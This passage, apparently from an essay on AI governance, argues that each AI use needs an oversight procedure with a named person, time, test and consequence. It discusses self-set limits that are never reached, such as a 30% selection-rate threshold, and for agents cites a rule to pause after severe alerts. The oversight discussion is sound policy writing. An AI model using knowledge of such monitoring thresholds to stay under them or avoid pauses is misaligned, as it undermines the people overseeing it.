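Another objection is that no single procedure can fit every use. The Finnish developers worked on chatbots, lighting and sensors for public spaces, and said that their way of working depended on the data, the technique and the client. To allow for such differences, Gaube and colleagues let organisations skip or change any item on their form, and Xu and colleagues' framework can also be adapted. Both are right that the content has to vary, because a 15-error limit on transcripts, for example, is irrelevant to air traffic control.

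Every use of AI needs a procedure that specifies a named person, a time, a test and a consequence, but these details can differ between uses. If each organisation sets its own, it may choose limits it will never reach. An employer who stops using an AI tool only when one group's selection rate falls below 30% of another's has a complete procedure, but would almost never have to act on it. Publishing the limits would let outsiders object, and a regulator could set a minimum for the most harmful uses.

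Agents are the hardest case because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do in several hundred steps. But a procedure can still define what happens when an overseer encounters something unforeseen. For example, OpenAI's rule that responders pause after a severe alert unless they can rule it out within 30 minutes applies whether or not anyone foresaw the problem.
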